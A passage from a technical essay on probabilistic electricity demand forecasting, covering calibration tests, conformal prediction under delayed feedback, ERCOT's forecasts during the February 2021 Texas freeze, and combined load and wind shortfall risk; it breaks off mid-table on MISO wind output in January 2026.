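A neural network frozen at the start of 2020 had an error of nearly 39 MW. Correcting its forecasts with its errors from the last 24 available hours reduced this to 16.7 MW, and adjusting its final layer with a Kalman filter reduced it to about 12.4 MW. Combining 28 models gave an error of 10.9 MW. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) describes the third-placed entry, which also reweighted many models as results came in.

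The winning team's error would have been slightly lower, at 10.51 MW, if it had kept its original setup all month. Instead, it changed the set of models and their weighting several times. On 8 February it used a single model because that model had performed best over the previous week, which is a weak basis for choosing one.

Researchers have kept using the data, and *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) applied a new method to them. But the competition provides limited evidence about extremes, because by January 2021 the models had ten months of data on the changed behaviour. Contestants also submitted single numbers, so the ranking does not show whether any of the systems could estimate uncertainty correctly.

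### Warnings from the inputs

A model can produce a forecast even when its input is unlike anything in its training data. The operator can check for such inputs separately, and can do so several days ahead because the inputs include the weather forecast.

One approach measures how far the new inputs lie from the training data. The distance should take into account which inputs usually go together, as the Mahalanobis distance D does. For two inputs, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from its average (z₁ and z₂), with correlation ρ between them,

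D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the inputs are today's and tomorrow's temperatures, with a correlation of 0.8. If both days are two standard deviations colder than average, D is 2.1, which is unusual but not alarming. If today is two standard deviations warmer than average and tomorrow is two colder, D is 6.3. Neither temperature is extreme, but the training data probably contains no such drop from one day to the next.

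Distance from the average works badly when the data form several clusters, such as summer and winter days. A density estimate, which approximates p(x) from the training days, handles this better. It flags new inputs that fall in a sparse region, for example one with a lower density than 99% of the training days. With many inputs, though, nearly every day is far from all the others in some respect, so the choice of inputs matters a lot.

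The third approach uses disagreement within an ensemble, which is a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Such models tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where they have to extrapolate. If model k forecasts a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ², the variance of the combined forecast is

total variance = average of σₖ² + variance of the μₖ

Suppose five networks predict 66, 68, 71, 75 and 80 GW for a forecast temperature of −15°C, each with its own standard deviation of 2 GW. The spread between their predictions adds a standard deviation of 5 GW, which brings the total to 5.4 GW. On a mild day the five predictions might differ by only 0.2 GW, and the total would stay close to 2 GW.

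Debnath and Mia get a similar spread from one network by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and random noise in some of its layers. On PJM data, their model's CRPS was 7.4% better than that of an ensemble of separately trained networks. Its coverage was also good in heatwaves and cold snaps, but this isn't evidence for the disagreement method alone, because the model also corrects its quantiles after training.

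Agreement between models does not prove they are right. Decision trees cannot extrapolate, so an ensemble of them can agree on a load that is far too low. ERCOT's two newer tools could fail in this way because they consist mostly of tree-based models. An operator with such models would do better to check how far new inputs are from the training data, or how dense the training data is around them.

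These checks measure how unfamiliar a day is, not how wrong the forecast will be. A record warm day in April may be unfamiliar but still easy to forecast. And if the weather forecast misses a cold spell, a check on the inputs will miss it too. Checks on weather and calendar inputs would also have failed in March 2020, when both looked normal. Recent load, another common input, looked unusual within days, but by then the forecasts had already gone wrong.

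### Warnings from the errors

The remaining evidence comes from the forecast's own results. A calibrated forecast has evenly spread PIT values, but standard tests for even spread require the analyst to choose the number of days in advance. An analyst who repeats such a test every morning and stops at the first significant result will raise false alarms much more often than the stated 5%.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, solve this by treating the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets each day that the forecast is miscalibrated. The bets must be fair or unfavourable if the forecast is calibrated, meaning that the expected multiplier is at most 1. Large gains are then evidence against the forecast. Ville's inequality, a result about such betting processes, bounds the chance of a false alarm:

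P(capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the test raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20. The tester can check it every day for any number of years, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

Take a simple bet that load will be higher than forecast. The capital is multiplied by 1.9 if the outcome lands in the top tenth of the forecast distribution and by 0.9 if it does not. For a calibrated forecast, the expected multiplier is

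0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

so the bet is fair. After four outcomes in a row in the top tenth the capital is 13.0, and after five it is 24.8, which passes 20.

Five days is slow for a storm. A bolder bet, which is also fair, multiplies the capital by 5.5 on a day in the top tenth and by 0.5 on any other day. Its capital passes 20 after two days in the top tenth (5.5² = 30.25), but it shrinks quickly on the other days. The cautious bet also loses capital on those days, but more slowly. After 100 days with exactly ten outcomes in the top tenth, its capital is down to about 0.05, and it would then need ten such outcomes in a row instead of five to raise the alarm. An operator could start a new account each month, but every new account adds its own chance of a false alarm. Keeping a separate account for each of the 24 hours would also add false alarms, with as many as 1.2 expected in total. Averaging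 the capital of the 24 accounts keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

Arnold and colleagues choose the bets from the data. They estimate the shape of the past PIT values and bet that the next one will follow it:

multiplier = f(Z), where f is the density estimated from earlier PIT values

If past outcomes landed too often near 1, f is above 1 there, and the capital grows when another outcome lands near 1. In simulations with 360 forecasts, these tests detected bias and wrong widths about as often as established tests that allow the data to be checked only once. There is also a version for forecasts that consist of a few quantiles, as many grid forecasts do.

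The team applied the method to forecasts for 22 German weather stations. For 24-hour wind forecasts at Schwerin, the PIT values over the whole period of about five years looked nearly even. Yet the test's capital had passed ten million at the end of 2011, then collapsed because the bias changed direction, so a single check at the end of the period would have found nothing. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) warns that falling capital can mean either that the forecast is calibrated or that it has begun to fail in a new way. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses such tests in simulated real-time monitoring, where a sustained rise in capital is informative even before it reaches the alarm level.

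Day-ahead forecasts bring a further difficulty, because they overlap. When a forecaster issues Wednesday's forecast on Tuesday morning, Tuesday's evening peak is still unknown. One bad weather forecast can push both days into the top tenth, even if the load forecast is calibrated in the long run, so the tester cannot simply multiply the results of consecutive days. Arnold and colleagues divide the days into h separate accounts, where h is the number of steps between forecast and outcome, and average them. For h above 1, the alarm level rises to

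e × ln(h) / α, where e ≈ 2.718

and the test compares it with the average of the highest capital that each account has reached. With two accounts, one for odd days and one for even days, the level is 37.7 instead of 20. The cautious bet now needs twelve days in a row in the top tenth. For a single test on hourly forecasts 40 hours ahead, the level would be about 200. What an operator should do once an alarm sounds is a separate question, but in a short storm this kind of alarm will probably come too late to influence which plants start.

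### Conformal prediction

An operator can also correct the intervals after detecting miscalibration. Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors and guarantees their coverage under stated assumptions. It works with any model, including one that outputs only a single number for each forecast.

In split conformal prediction, the simplest form of the method, the forecaster sets aside some days the model did not train on and records the absolute error on each. With 99 such errors and a target of 90% coverage, the forecaster takes the 90th smallest, say 3,300 MW. If tomorrow's forecast is 50,000 MW, the interval runs from 46,700 to 53,300 MW. Tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest.

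This argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. If the 99 errors come from mild days and there is a freeze tomorrow, tomorrow's error is more likely than the others to be the largest. Lockdown violated the exchangeability assumption in the same way.

Even with exchangeability, the guarantee would not assure an operator of coverage on extreme days, because it applies to the average over all days. The invented forecast with only 20% coverage on its ten coldest days would satisfy it. The number of past errors also limits how far into the tail an interval can reach. A finite 99.9% interval requires at least 999 past errors, nearly three years of daily peaks, unless the forecaster extrapolates, as some conformal methods do with extreme value theory.

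When only the inputs have shifted, a forecaster can reweight past errors so that days resembling the new conditions count for more. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that this works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same and the forecaster can accurately estimate how much more or less common each input has become. Reweighting would not have helped in lockdown, because that relation changed. It would help on a day at −7°C if the record includes a few such days, but not at −15°C if it includes none.

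### Adaptive intervals and a two-day storm

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that drops the assumption of exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the miss rate that the method aims for at step t. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. The interval uses the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past errors, so a lower αₜ makes it wider. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval becomes unbounded and covers every possible outcome.

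They proved that after T steps, for any sequence of outcomes whatever,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a target of 0.1, a starting value of 0.1 and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, the right side is 181/T. Over ten years of daily peaks, the average miss rate is therefore guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points of its target. Over a single year the margin is nearly 50 points, so the guarantee rules out very little. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the ordinary conformal one, since it holds only on average over the data stream.

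Average coverage can also be correct when the intervals are useless. For example, intervals that cover every outcome on nine days and none on the tenth have 90% coverage. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) discusses a milder version of this criticism, that the method may alternate between intervals that are too narrow and too wide instead of finding the right width.

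In a storm, the main problem is that αₜ adjusts too slowly. With the same settings, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045. Starting from 0.1 with one update a day, αₜ takes 23 days to fall below 0, even if every outcome misses. Two misses in a two-day storm lower it only to 0.091, which replaces a 90% interval with a 90.9% interval.

Updating every hour gives 48 chances in two days, but day-ahead forecasts need the outcomes sooner than they arrive. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version for outcomes that arrive τ steps late:

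αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

They show that this amounts to τ separate sequences, each updated once every τ steps. With hourly forecasts and a 24-hour delay, each hour of the day has its own sequence, which is updated once a day. Each sequence again gets two updates during the storm. The bound on the long-run miss rate also grows with the delay. For a year of hourly forecasts, the margin rises from about 2 percentage points without a delay to nearly 50 with a 24-hour delay.

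The forecaster could also keep a single αₜ and update it as soon as each result arrives. Suppose a storm lasts all of Monday and Tuesday, every hourly interval misses during it, and the forecaster issues the next day's intervals at 8:00, as in the 2021 competition. By 8:00 on Monday there have been eight misses, so αₜ is 0.064 and Tuesday gets 93.6% intervals instead of 90%. By 8:00 on Tuesday there have been 32 misses, so the intervals become unbounded for Wednesday, when the storm is already over.

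The results that were still outstanding then lower αₜ further, to −0.112 by 8:00 on Wednesday. Each covered hour raises it by only 0.0005, so the intervals stay unbounded for eleven days, all of them after the storm. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes this overshoot in general terms, noting that when outcomes are delayed, a forecaster may issue several predictions before seeing the effect of an update. For one of the methods it tests, the paper therefore limits the step size to 0.5 divided by the delay.

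A long-run guarantee may not reveal the problem. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses a related rule that adjusts the interval width directly and applies each result as it arrives. A delay of τ steps adds only τ/T to the bound over T steps, or 0.3 percentage points for a 24-hour delay over a year of hourly forecasts. An operator learns more from the worst week than from this average, so El Halabi and Brandt report the largest gap between actual and target miss rates over any run of 100 or 250 consecutive steps.

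### Larger steps and faster recovery

A larger step speeds up the reaction. With γ at 0.05, three misses in a row make the interval unbounded. But a single ordinary miss, expected one day in ten, also widens a 90% interval to 94.5%, and it takes nine successes to bring it back to 90%. The 2022 paper by Gibbs and Candès avoids choosing one step size by running several copies of the method with different steps and giving more weight to those that did best recently, so larger steps can gain weight after an abrupt change. Gibbs and Candès tested this on stock market volatility and COVID-19 case counts, not on electricity.

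Tests on electricity data show good average coverage. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites work by Kath and Ziel in which conformal 90% intervals for prices covered between 89.5% and 90.3% of outcomes, compared with 80.9% for a common quantile regression method, although the conformal intervals were wider. It also cites a study of European day-ahead prices in which a feedback method raised coverage from about 74% to its target of 80% after conditions had shifted. These price results are averages, so they don't show how quickly coverage recovered. For load, El Halabi and Brandt mention 2024 work by Szabadváry that keeps a separate adaptive sequence for each forecast horizon and illustrates it on electricity demand, but doesn't study the delay systematically.

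Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, address another cause of slow recovery, which is that ordinary adaptive methods keep the errors made by an outdated model. Jun and Ohn refit the model whenever an outcome arrives and recompute all the recent errors as if the new model had made the forecasts. In a simulation with an abrupt change, their intervals covered 90.5% of outcomes and were 30% narrower than those of the same type of model with unrevised errors. On electricity price data, their method's coverage stayed nearly constant, while the other methods' coverage dropped sharply and recovered slowly. But each forecast was for the next step only, with the latest price already known, an advantage that a day-ahead forecaster does not have. The method also needs a model with a convenient formula for recomputing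 the errors.

Whether a delay matters depends on how long conditions persist. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay τ by the memory L of the errors, the time over which their correlation falls to about 37%. In their simplest simulated process, the correlation remaining when the result arrives is

correlation after the delay = exp(−τ / L)

If the errors have a memory of two weeks, as they might in a lockdown, their correlation after a one-day delay is still 0.93, so yesterday's error predicts today's very well. If the memory is half a day, as it might be while a cold front passes, the correlation is only 0.14. In their simulations of this process, the ratio τ/L explained the quality of the intervals well, but it explained less when the errors changed in size instead of direction.

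For a short storm, the more promising approach is to base the interval's width on the inputs, so that it can widen before any outcome falls outside it. The forecaster divides each past error by the model's uncertainty estimate for that day, takes the 90% quantile of these ratios, and multiplies it by the estimate for tomorrow. Kath and Ziel scale price errors in this way, and *EnergyMamba* (2026) combines a similar scaling with adaptive updates for energy consumption. Suppose the quantile is 1.65. With an estimated standard deviation of 2 GW, the interval extends 3.3 GW on either side of the forecast. If the five networks from the earlier example disagree about a day at −15°C and the standard deviation rises to 5.4 GW, the interval extends 8.9 GW on either side.

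The scale has to suit conditions on the day of delivery, not the day of the forecast. El Halabi and Brandt found that scaling by current conditions can make intervals worse as the delay grows relative to the memory. The operator can use a weather forecast to estimate conditions at delivery, but neither the forecast nor ratios from mild days can show whether 5.4 GW is the right amount of uncertainty at −15°C. The operator therefore has to check the scaling on past cold spells, preferably several.

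## February 2021: the forecasts before and during the Texas freeze

Shortly after 1:00 on 15 February 2021, ERCOT began shedding load in Texas and continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died, mostly from causes connected with the outages. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, investigated jointly and published *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). ERCOT's seasonal outlook had allowed for far too little demand, while its forecasts from the last two days were much closer. But power plant failures were the main cause of the blackout.

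### The seasonal outlook

Before each season, ERCOT publishes an outlook that compares expected peak load with expected capacity. For the winter of 2020–21 it forecast a peak of 57,699 MW, with 67,208 MW as an extreme case. The winter record was then 65,750 MW, from January 2018. FERC and NERC call the two forecasts "50/50" and "90/10", because the peak should exceed the first in half of all winters and the second in one winter out of ten. They are therefore the 50% and 90% quantiles of the winter peak, although the outlook gave no probabilities.

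Lee and Dessler (2022), in *The Impact of Neglecting Climate Change and Variability on ERCOT's Forecasts*, explain that the extreme case assumed a return of the temperatures of winter 2011. ERCOT expected 82,513 MW of capacity and allowed for up to 13,953 MW of outages, which it considered the 95th percentile. Even its worst case left a small reserve:

82,513 − 67,208 − 13,953 = 1,352 MW

A normal distribution fitted to the two quantiles gives an idea of how unlikely higher loads were under the outlook, although other distributions would also fit. The 90% quantile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation would be about 7,400 MW. FERC and NERC estimate that demand in the freeze reached 76,819 MW. Under this normal distribution, a peak that high would occur in about one winter in 200.

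One such winter is weak evidence against the outlook, especially since people examined the outlook closely only because the winter was so bad. Lee and Dessler avoided this selection bias by testing the outlook against simulated winters. They took 39 runs of a climate model that differ only in their random weather, and calculated the peak load for each winter from 2016 to 2025, holding population and other non-weather factors at their 2021 levels. The most likely peak was very close to ERCOT's 57,699 MW, so the middle of the outlook was sound. But 19% of the simulated winters exceeded the extreme case, nearly twice the intended 10%, and 1.5% exceeded 83 GW, compared with only 0.03% under the normal curve.

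The outlook was therefore roughly right about an ordinary winter, off by a factor of two at its 90% quantile, and probably much further off beyond that. The exact factors depend on Lee and Dessler's load model, which gives higher demand in extreme cold than ERCOT's estimates do.

### The last week

ERCOT's meteorologist began warning on 28 January that cold like that of 2011 was possible, and ERCOT sent plant owners increasingly urgent notices from 8 February. Its forecasters normally use one load model for a whole day, but that week they used different models for different hours, so the load forecasts reflect human judgement as well as the models.

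Nobody measured the true demand on Monday 15 February, so the table compares the forecasts with two estimates: 76,819 MW from FERC and NERC, and 82,000 MW from Lee and Dessler. The daily forecasts are calculated from the percentage errors FERC and NERC published.

| Forecast | Peak load (MW) | Error if demand was 76,819 MW | Error if demand was 82,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal, expected | 57,699 | −24.9% | −29.6% |
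| Seasonal, extreme case | 67,208 | −12.5% | −18.0% |
| Five days ahead | 69,940 | −9.0% | −14.7% |
| Four days ahead | 73,290 | −4.6% | −10.6% |
| Three days ahead | 73,650 | −4.1% | −10.2% |
| Two days ahead | 76,540 | −0.4% | −6.7% |
| One day ahead | 76,780 | −0.05% | −6.4% |

Five days ahead, the forecast was already above the seasonal extreme case. The five-day forecast was less accurate for the neighbouring southern part of MISO, whose grid runs from the Canadian border to the Gulf coast. It was 17.9% too low, though the day-ahead error was only 1.2%.

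The most reliable test of the Texas forecasts is the day before the blackout. For Sunday 14 February, ERCOT's day-ahead forecast was 70,327 MW. Load that evening reached 69,871 MW, and ERCOT supplied all of it. The forecast was 0.7% too high on a day when load broke the previous winter record by more than 4,000 MW. This is a good result in unfamiliar conditions, but it is one day, and Monday was colder. (Other counts of the Sunday peak are slightly lower. ERCOT (2021) gave a preliminary 69,692 MW in its monthly overview, and EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, gives an hourly figure of 69,215 MWh.)

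### The plants that failed

ERCOT had every available plant running on Sunday. Plants began to fail faster at about 22:00, and within three hours the grid had lost roughly another 6,000 MW of generation. At 1:20 on Monday, ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shedding. Load was then 64,256 MW, lower than on Sunday evening and in the seasonal extreme case, so demand above the forecasts did not trigger the cuts.

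The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, falls when generation is too low to meet demand. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, protective relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of additional generation, which could have blacked out the entire grid. ERCOT's orders to shed load reached 10,500 MW by 2:00 and 20,000 MW by 19:00.

From Monday morning to Wednesday afternoon, an average of 34,000 MW of capacity was out of service, almost two and a half times what the seasonal outlook allowed for. Subtracting load and outages from the expected capacity of 82,513 MW shows how much each error mattered.

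| Peak load | Surplus or shortage with the outlook's 13,953 MW of outages | Surplus or shortage with 34,000 MW of outages |
|---|---|---|
| 57,699 MW (expected) | +10,861 MW | −9,186 MW |
| 67,208 MW (extreme case) | +1,352 MW | −18,695 MW |
| 76,819 MW (estimated) | −8,259 MW | −28,306 MW |

The calculation is rough because ERCOT's outlook and the inquiry counted wind and outages slightly differently. It still shows that with so many plants out of service, the grid could not have met even an ordinary winter peak. The high demand would also have caused a shortage of about 8,000 MW even if outages had stayed within the planned range.

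Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, freezing equipment accounted for 44% of the plant failures, and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, accounted for another 31%. The cold weather raised demand and disabled plants at the same time. Planners can assess this dependence only by looking at demand and plant failures together.

### What a calibrated demand forecast could have changed

A calibrated seasonal outlook could have given an earlier warning. Lee and Dessler's simulated winters imply a 90% quantile of about 71 GW instead of 67.2 GW. With ERCOT's figures for capacity and outages, the worst case would have been a shortage of about 2,400 MW instead of a reserve of 1,352 MW. In November, that would have been a reason to sign contracts with more customers willing to cut their use, or to plan for longer power cuts. FERC and NERC found that the existing plans were for much smaller and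 shorter cuts. This is partly why some utilities could not rotate the cuts and left the same customers without power for days.

Better forecasts three to five days ahead might have helped some plant owners buy fuel. Because Monday was a public holiday, traders sold most of the gas for Saturday to Tuesday on Friday 12 February. ERCOT's forecast that day was still about 3,200 MW below the inquiry's estimate of demand. A higher forecast would have given owners more reason to buy gas before the weekend, but it would not have raised Texas gas production, which at its lowest was 70% below its January average.

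By Sunday, a better demand forecast could have changed very little. Every available plant was already running, and ERCOT's connections to other grids could bring in at most 1,220 MW. ERCOT didn't know how many plants would fail, which a demand forecast doesn't predict. Many plant owners didn't know either, since 81% of the freeze-related failures happened at temperatures warmer than the plant's stated design limit.

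### Demand that nobody measured

Meters record served load, the electricity that customers actually receive. *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* (2024) points out that this equals demand only while there is enough generation. During load shedding,

demand = served load + what disconnected customers would have used

and nobody can observe the second term. An analyst could add the amount of load shedding that ERCOT ordered, but utilities usually cut more than the order requires, and ice also brought down power lines. Homes that have gone cold also use more when the power returns than they would have without the cut.

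Lee and Dessler instead estimated demand from temperature. For each winter since 1996 with usable data, they fitted a curve to daily average load:

load = C₀ + C₁T + C₂T^1.75

where T is the average temperature weighted by population. They let the curve shift over the years as Texas grew, converted daily averages to hourly peaks, and entered the temperatures of February 2021. The result was 82 GW. For earlier winters the method reproduces the seasonal peak with a typical error of 1.5 GW, but the coldest day of 2021 was 3.4°C colder than that of 2011, so the estimate extends the curve into cold for which there are no undisturbed load data. The curve also treats every day of the week alike, and offices that were closed for Monday's holiday may have reduced demand.

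ERCOT told Lee and Dessler that its estimate was 76 GW, close to the figure in the FERC and NERC report. They could not find out why it differed from theirs because ERCOT's model and data are not public. If ERCOT made its estimate by running its load model on the actual weather, as it does for its monthly backcasts, then the day-ahead error of 0.05% shows mainly that the weather forecast was good, because an error in the load model would affect the forecast and the estimate equally and cancel out.

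Sunday's served load was already 2,663 MW above the seasonal outlook's extreme case, and both estimates of Monday's demand are far higher, so the outlook was too low whichever estimate is used. The choice matters much more for the day-ahead forecast, which was about 40 MW too low if demand was 76,819 MW and 5,220 MW too low if it was 82,000 MW. The larger error is more than twice the 2,300 MW of reserves below which ERCOT declares an emergency.

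ERCOT's forecast was a single number, so its calibration cannot be checked directly. If it had been a normal distribution around 76,780 MW with a standard deviation of 2,300 MW (3%), the PIT value would be an unremarkable 0.51 with the lower estimate and 0.99, a one-in-a-hundred miss, with the higher one. Sunday's accurate forecast is some reason to prefer the lower estimate, but the curve may have steepened in Monday's greater cold.

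ERCOT reported a day-ahead forecast error below 3% for February 2021 in its monthly overview, but it excluded 15 to 19 February, so the figure does not show how accurate the forecasts were on those days. Including them would not have solved the problem, because the error would have been measured against the power supplied rather than the demand. If demand and forecast are both 70 GW and an operator can supply only 50 GW, a perfect forecast shows a 40% error.

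Served load can also distort the forecasts of models that update themselves. In the same example, a Kalman filter that corrects 20% of each error would lower its next forecast by 4 GW during a freeze. An operator therefore needs to pause such updates during load shedding or give the model an estimate of demand. Researchers who later tested models on this storm had to make the same choice.

A forecast can still receive a partial score on these days, because demand was at least as high as served load. If F is the forecast distribution and s the served load, the logarithmic score becomes

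−log(1 − F(s))

This penalises a forecast that gave little probability to loads above s. It is a fair score only if the supply limit gives no information about demand beyond the fact that demand exceeded s, which is doubtful when the same cold affects both. It is also often a weak test. For example, served load had fallen to 54,775 MW by 2:09 on Monday, and knowing that demand was higher than that is almost no help in evaluating a forecast of 76,780 MW.

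### An extreme case taken from one winter

The cold was rare but not unprecedented. The coldest day averaged −11.1°C across Texas, the lowest since at least 1981. Lee and Dessler fitted an extreme value distribution, a curve for yearly highs or lows, and found that a day this cold should occur about once in 55 years according to weather records and once in 87 years according to the climate model. T&D World's *ERCOT predicts record Texas electricity demand for summer* (2021) describes the storm as roughly a one-in-100 event. FERC and NERC compared five cold spells and found that December 1983 had been colder on several days in Dallas and Houston.

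Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because about 40 winters of records are too few to reliably distinguish a 55-year event from a 100-year one. The return period also depends on what one measures. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) models Texas winter loads back to 1950 and calculates separate return periods for the duration, severity and intensity of the power shortages that frosts would cause.

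By any of these estimates, 2011 was a poor model for the worst case. Dessler told S&P Global (2021) that the 2011 storm was a one-in-10-year event and the 2021 storm a one-in-75-year event, and that ERCOT used only the past 15 years of data. The chance that 15 winters include at least one 75-year event is

1 − (74/75)¹⁵ ≈ 18%

A planner using such a record will therefore usually have no example of the event that matters most. With 71 winters of data, the chance of having at least one example rises to about 61%.

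A short record can still give a reasonable estimate of how often a threshold will be passed. If winters came in random order, the next one would have a 1 in 16 chance of being colder than all of the previous 15. Conformal prediction uses the same ranking argument. But the coldest of 15 winters gives no information about how much colder a later one might be, and in 2021 the size of the excess did more damage than passing the threshold itself.

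The same cold also produces more load than it once did. *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* reports that 60% of residential buildings in Texas are heated mainly by electricity, up from 41% in 1997, and that the state's buildings hold heat relatively poorly. In severe cold, backup electric heaters switch on and load can climb steeply. Old weather data is therefore useful only with a current load model.

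FERC and NERC suggest building extreme cases only from past winters with severe cold, so that mild winters don't pull the estimates down. These cases would describe how likely a given peak is in a severe winter, and a planner would still have to multiply that probability by the chance of a severe winter. FERC and NERC also recommend adjusting the 50/50 forecast to reflect loads in past freezes. This seems less sound, because Lee and Dessler found that ERCOT's expected peak was about right. Raising it would make the 50/50 forecast less accurate without showing how likely extreme peaks are.

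Lee and Dessler advise against relying on a longer weather record, because the climate is changing, and recommend climate model ensembles instead. These can supply severe winters that the record lacks, but the load in those winters has to be estimated from a curve fitted mostly to milder days. The one recent chance to check that curve, on 15 February 2021, ended when load shedding began.

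## After Texas: checking demand, wind, solar and plant outages together

The Texas freeze raised demand and disabled power plants together. An operator can assess the combined effect by forecasting the supply margin, which is what remains of the available supply after meeting load:

margin M = available plant capacity + wind + solar + imports − load

Yu and Tang (2025), in *Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema*, describe two measures of shortage risk. The loss-of-load probability is P(M < 0). The expected unserved energy is the average demand the grid cannot meet, counting zero whenever there is enough supply. Regulators apply both to whole years, but an operator could calculate them for tomorrow evening.

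### Calibrated parts and a wrong total

Suppose there is a 5% chance tomorrow evening that load will exceed its 95% quantile, and a 5% chance that wind output will fall below its 5% quantile. The probability of both is

P(high load and low wind) = P(high load) × P(low wind, given high load)

If high load and low wind each have a 5% chance on a given evening, the chance of both depends on how they are related. If they are independent, it is 5% × 5% = 0.25%, or one evening in 400. If they always occur together, it is 5%, or one evening in 20. If low wind has a 40% chance on evenings with high load, it is 5% × 40% = 2%. The load and wind forecasts can each be perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so checking them separately cannot show which case applies.

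The same problem affects the whole distribution of the margin. In an invented example, the expected margin is 10 GW, and the forecast errors for load, wind and plant outages have standard deviations of 2, 3 and 2 GW. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the margin has a standard deviation of 4.1 GW and the chance of a shortage is 0.8%. If each pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.5, so that they tend to reduce the margin together, the standard deviation rises to 5.7 GW and the chance of a shortage to 4.1%.

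NERC's *Preparing the Grid for Wind Energy Droughts and Down-Ramps* (2026) describes a small case of this in Texas on 26 February 2008. Wind output began to fall two hours earlier than expected, just before the evening peak, and fell by 8 MW a minute instead of 5. A conventional plant also failed, and load was higher than forecast. ERCOT had to use its reserves and cut 1,150 MW of load from customers who had agreed to such cuts.

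### When wind and solar output stops

Low wind is not necessarily hard to forecast. On the morning of 6 June 2023, the combined wind output of ERCOT, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid to MISO's west, fell to 1,681 MW, less than 2% of capacity. Later that month, it reached almost 52,000 MW. According to NERC, the operators forecast the lull several days ahead and started other plants, and there was no emergency.

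Shutdowns are harder, because the power forecast can be wrong even when the wind forecast is right. Ice on the blades distorts their shape and can stop a turbine. Control systems also stop turbines below a set temperature. MISO's *2025-26 Winter Readiness Workshop* (2025) puts the potential loss of wind power at 24.4 GW at or below −30°F (−34°C), which is most of the region's wind fleet. Turbines also shut down to avoid damage in very strong winds, typically above about 25 metres per second, so their output falls from full power to zero.

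Snow can cover solar panels and keep output near zero even under a clear sky. Dust on panels usually reduces output more gradually, while a dust storm also blocks sunlight. *The Renewable IN-FERN-O*, published in Energy Bad Boys, a newsletter critical of wind and solar power, reports that New England's solar output peaked at 3% of capacity on 25 and 27 January 2026. The article doesn't separate the effect of snow on the panels from the effect of cloud.

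A normal distribution is a poor fit when a single event, such as icing, could remove much of the wind power. Before the January 2026 storm, SPP expected 11 GW of wind but saw a risk of losing more than half of it, according to RTO Insider's *Wind Output Enabled SPP Exports to Neighbors During Winter Storm Fern* (2026). Suppose icing had a 20% chance of occurring, and that wind output would average 11 GW without it and about 5 GW with it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 GW in either case. The overall average is 9.8 GW, but output near that level is unlikely in both cases. A normal distribution with the same overall mean and standard deviation gives a 6% chance of less than 6 GW, while the actual chance in this example is nearly 20%.

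The forecast therefore needs a separate probability of shutdown, p:

F(x) = p × F_shutdown(x) + (1 − p) × F_running(x)

For a single wind farm that stops completely, the shutdown part is a spike at exactly zero. The standard PIT check would give every zero the same value, Z = p, so the analyst instead draws Z at random between 0 and p. This restores the even spread if the forecast is calibrated.

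SPP had no icing, and wind output met the forecast. The warning could still have been right, because an event with a 20% risk usually doesn't happen. Testing p requires many icing forecasts, including forecasts for storms that turned out to be harmless.

Subtracting all the iced capacity from the forecast would also be wrong. ERCOT (2026) reports that icing made about 13.5 GW of wind capacity unavailable in the same storm, but that the loss of power was smaller because wind speeds were also low. If those turbines would have run at 30% of capacity without ice, for example, the icing reduced output by only about 4 GW.

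### The dispute over MISO's wind output in January 2026

Advocates drew opposite conclusions from MISO's wind output in this storm. Energy Bad Boys reports that output fell from over 60% of capacity to 7% around midnight on 24 January, and argues that wind failed when the region needed it. Goggin (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation*, reports nearly ten times as much output at peak demand and concludes that wind performed well. Modo Energy, a market research firm, reports that output rose from 2,900 MW overnight to 19,500 MW by the morning of 24 January.

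These figures are compatible because they refer to different hours. The table compares them with 8,283 MW, Goggin's figure for MISO's accredited wind capacity, which is the output the market pays wind farms to provide at peak demand.

| Time | Wind output (MW) | Share of accredited capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around midnight, start of 24 January | 2,390 | 29% | Energy Bad Boys |
| Morning of 24 January | 19,500 | 235% | Modo Energy |
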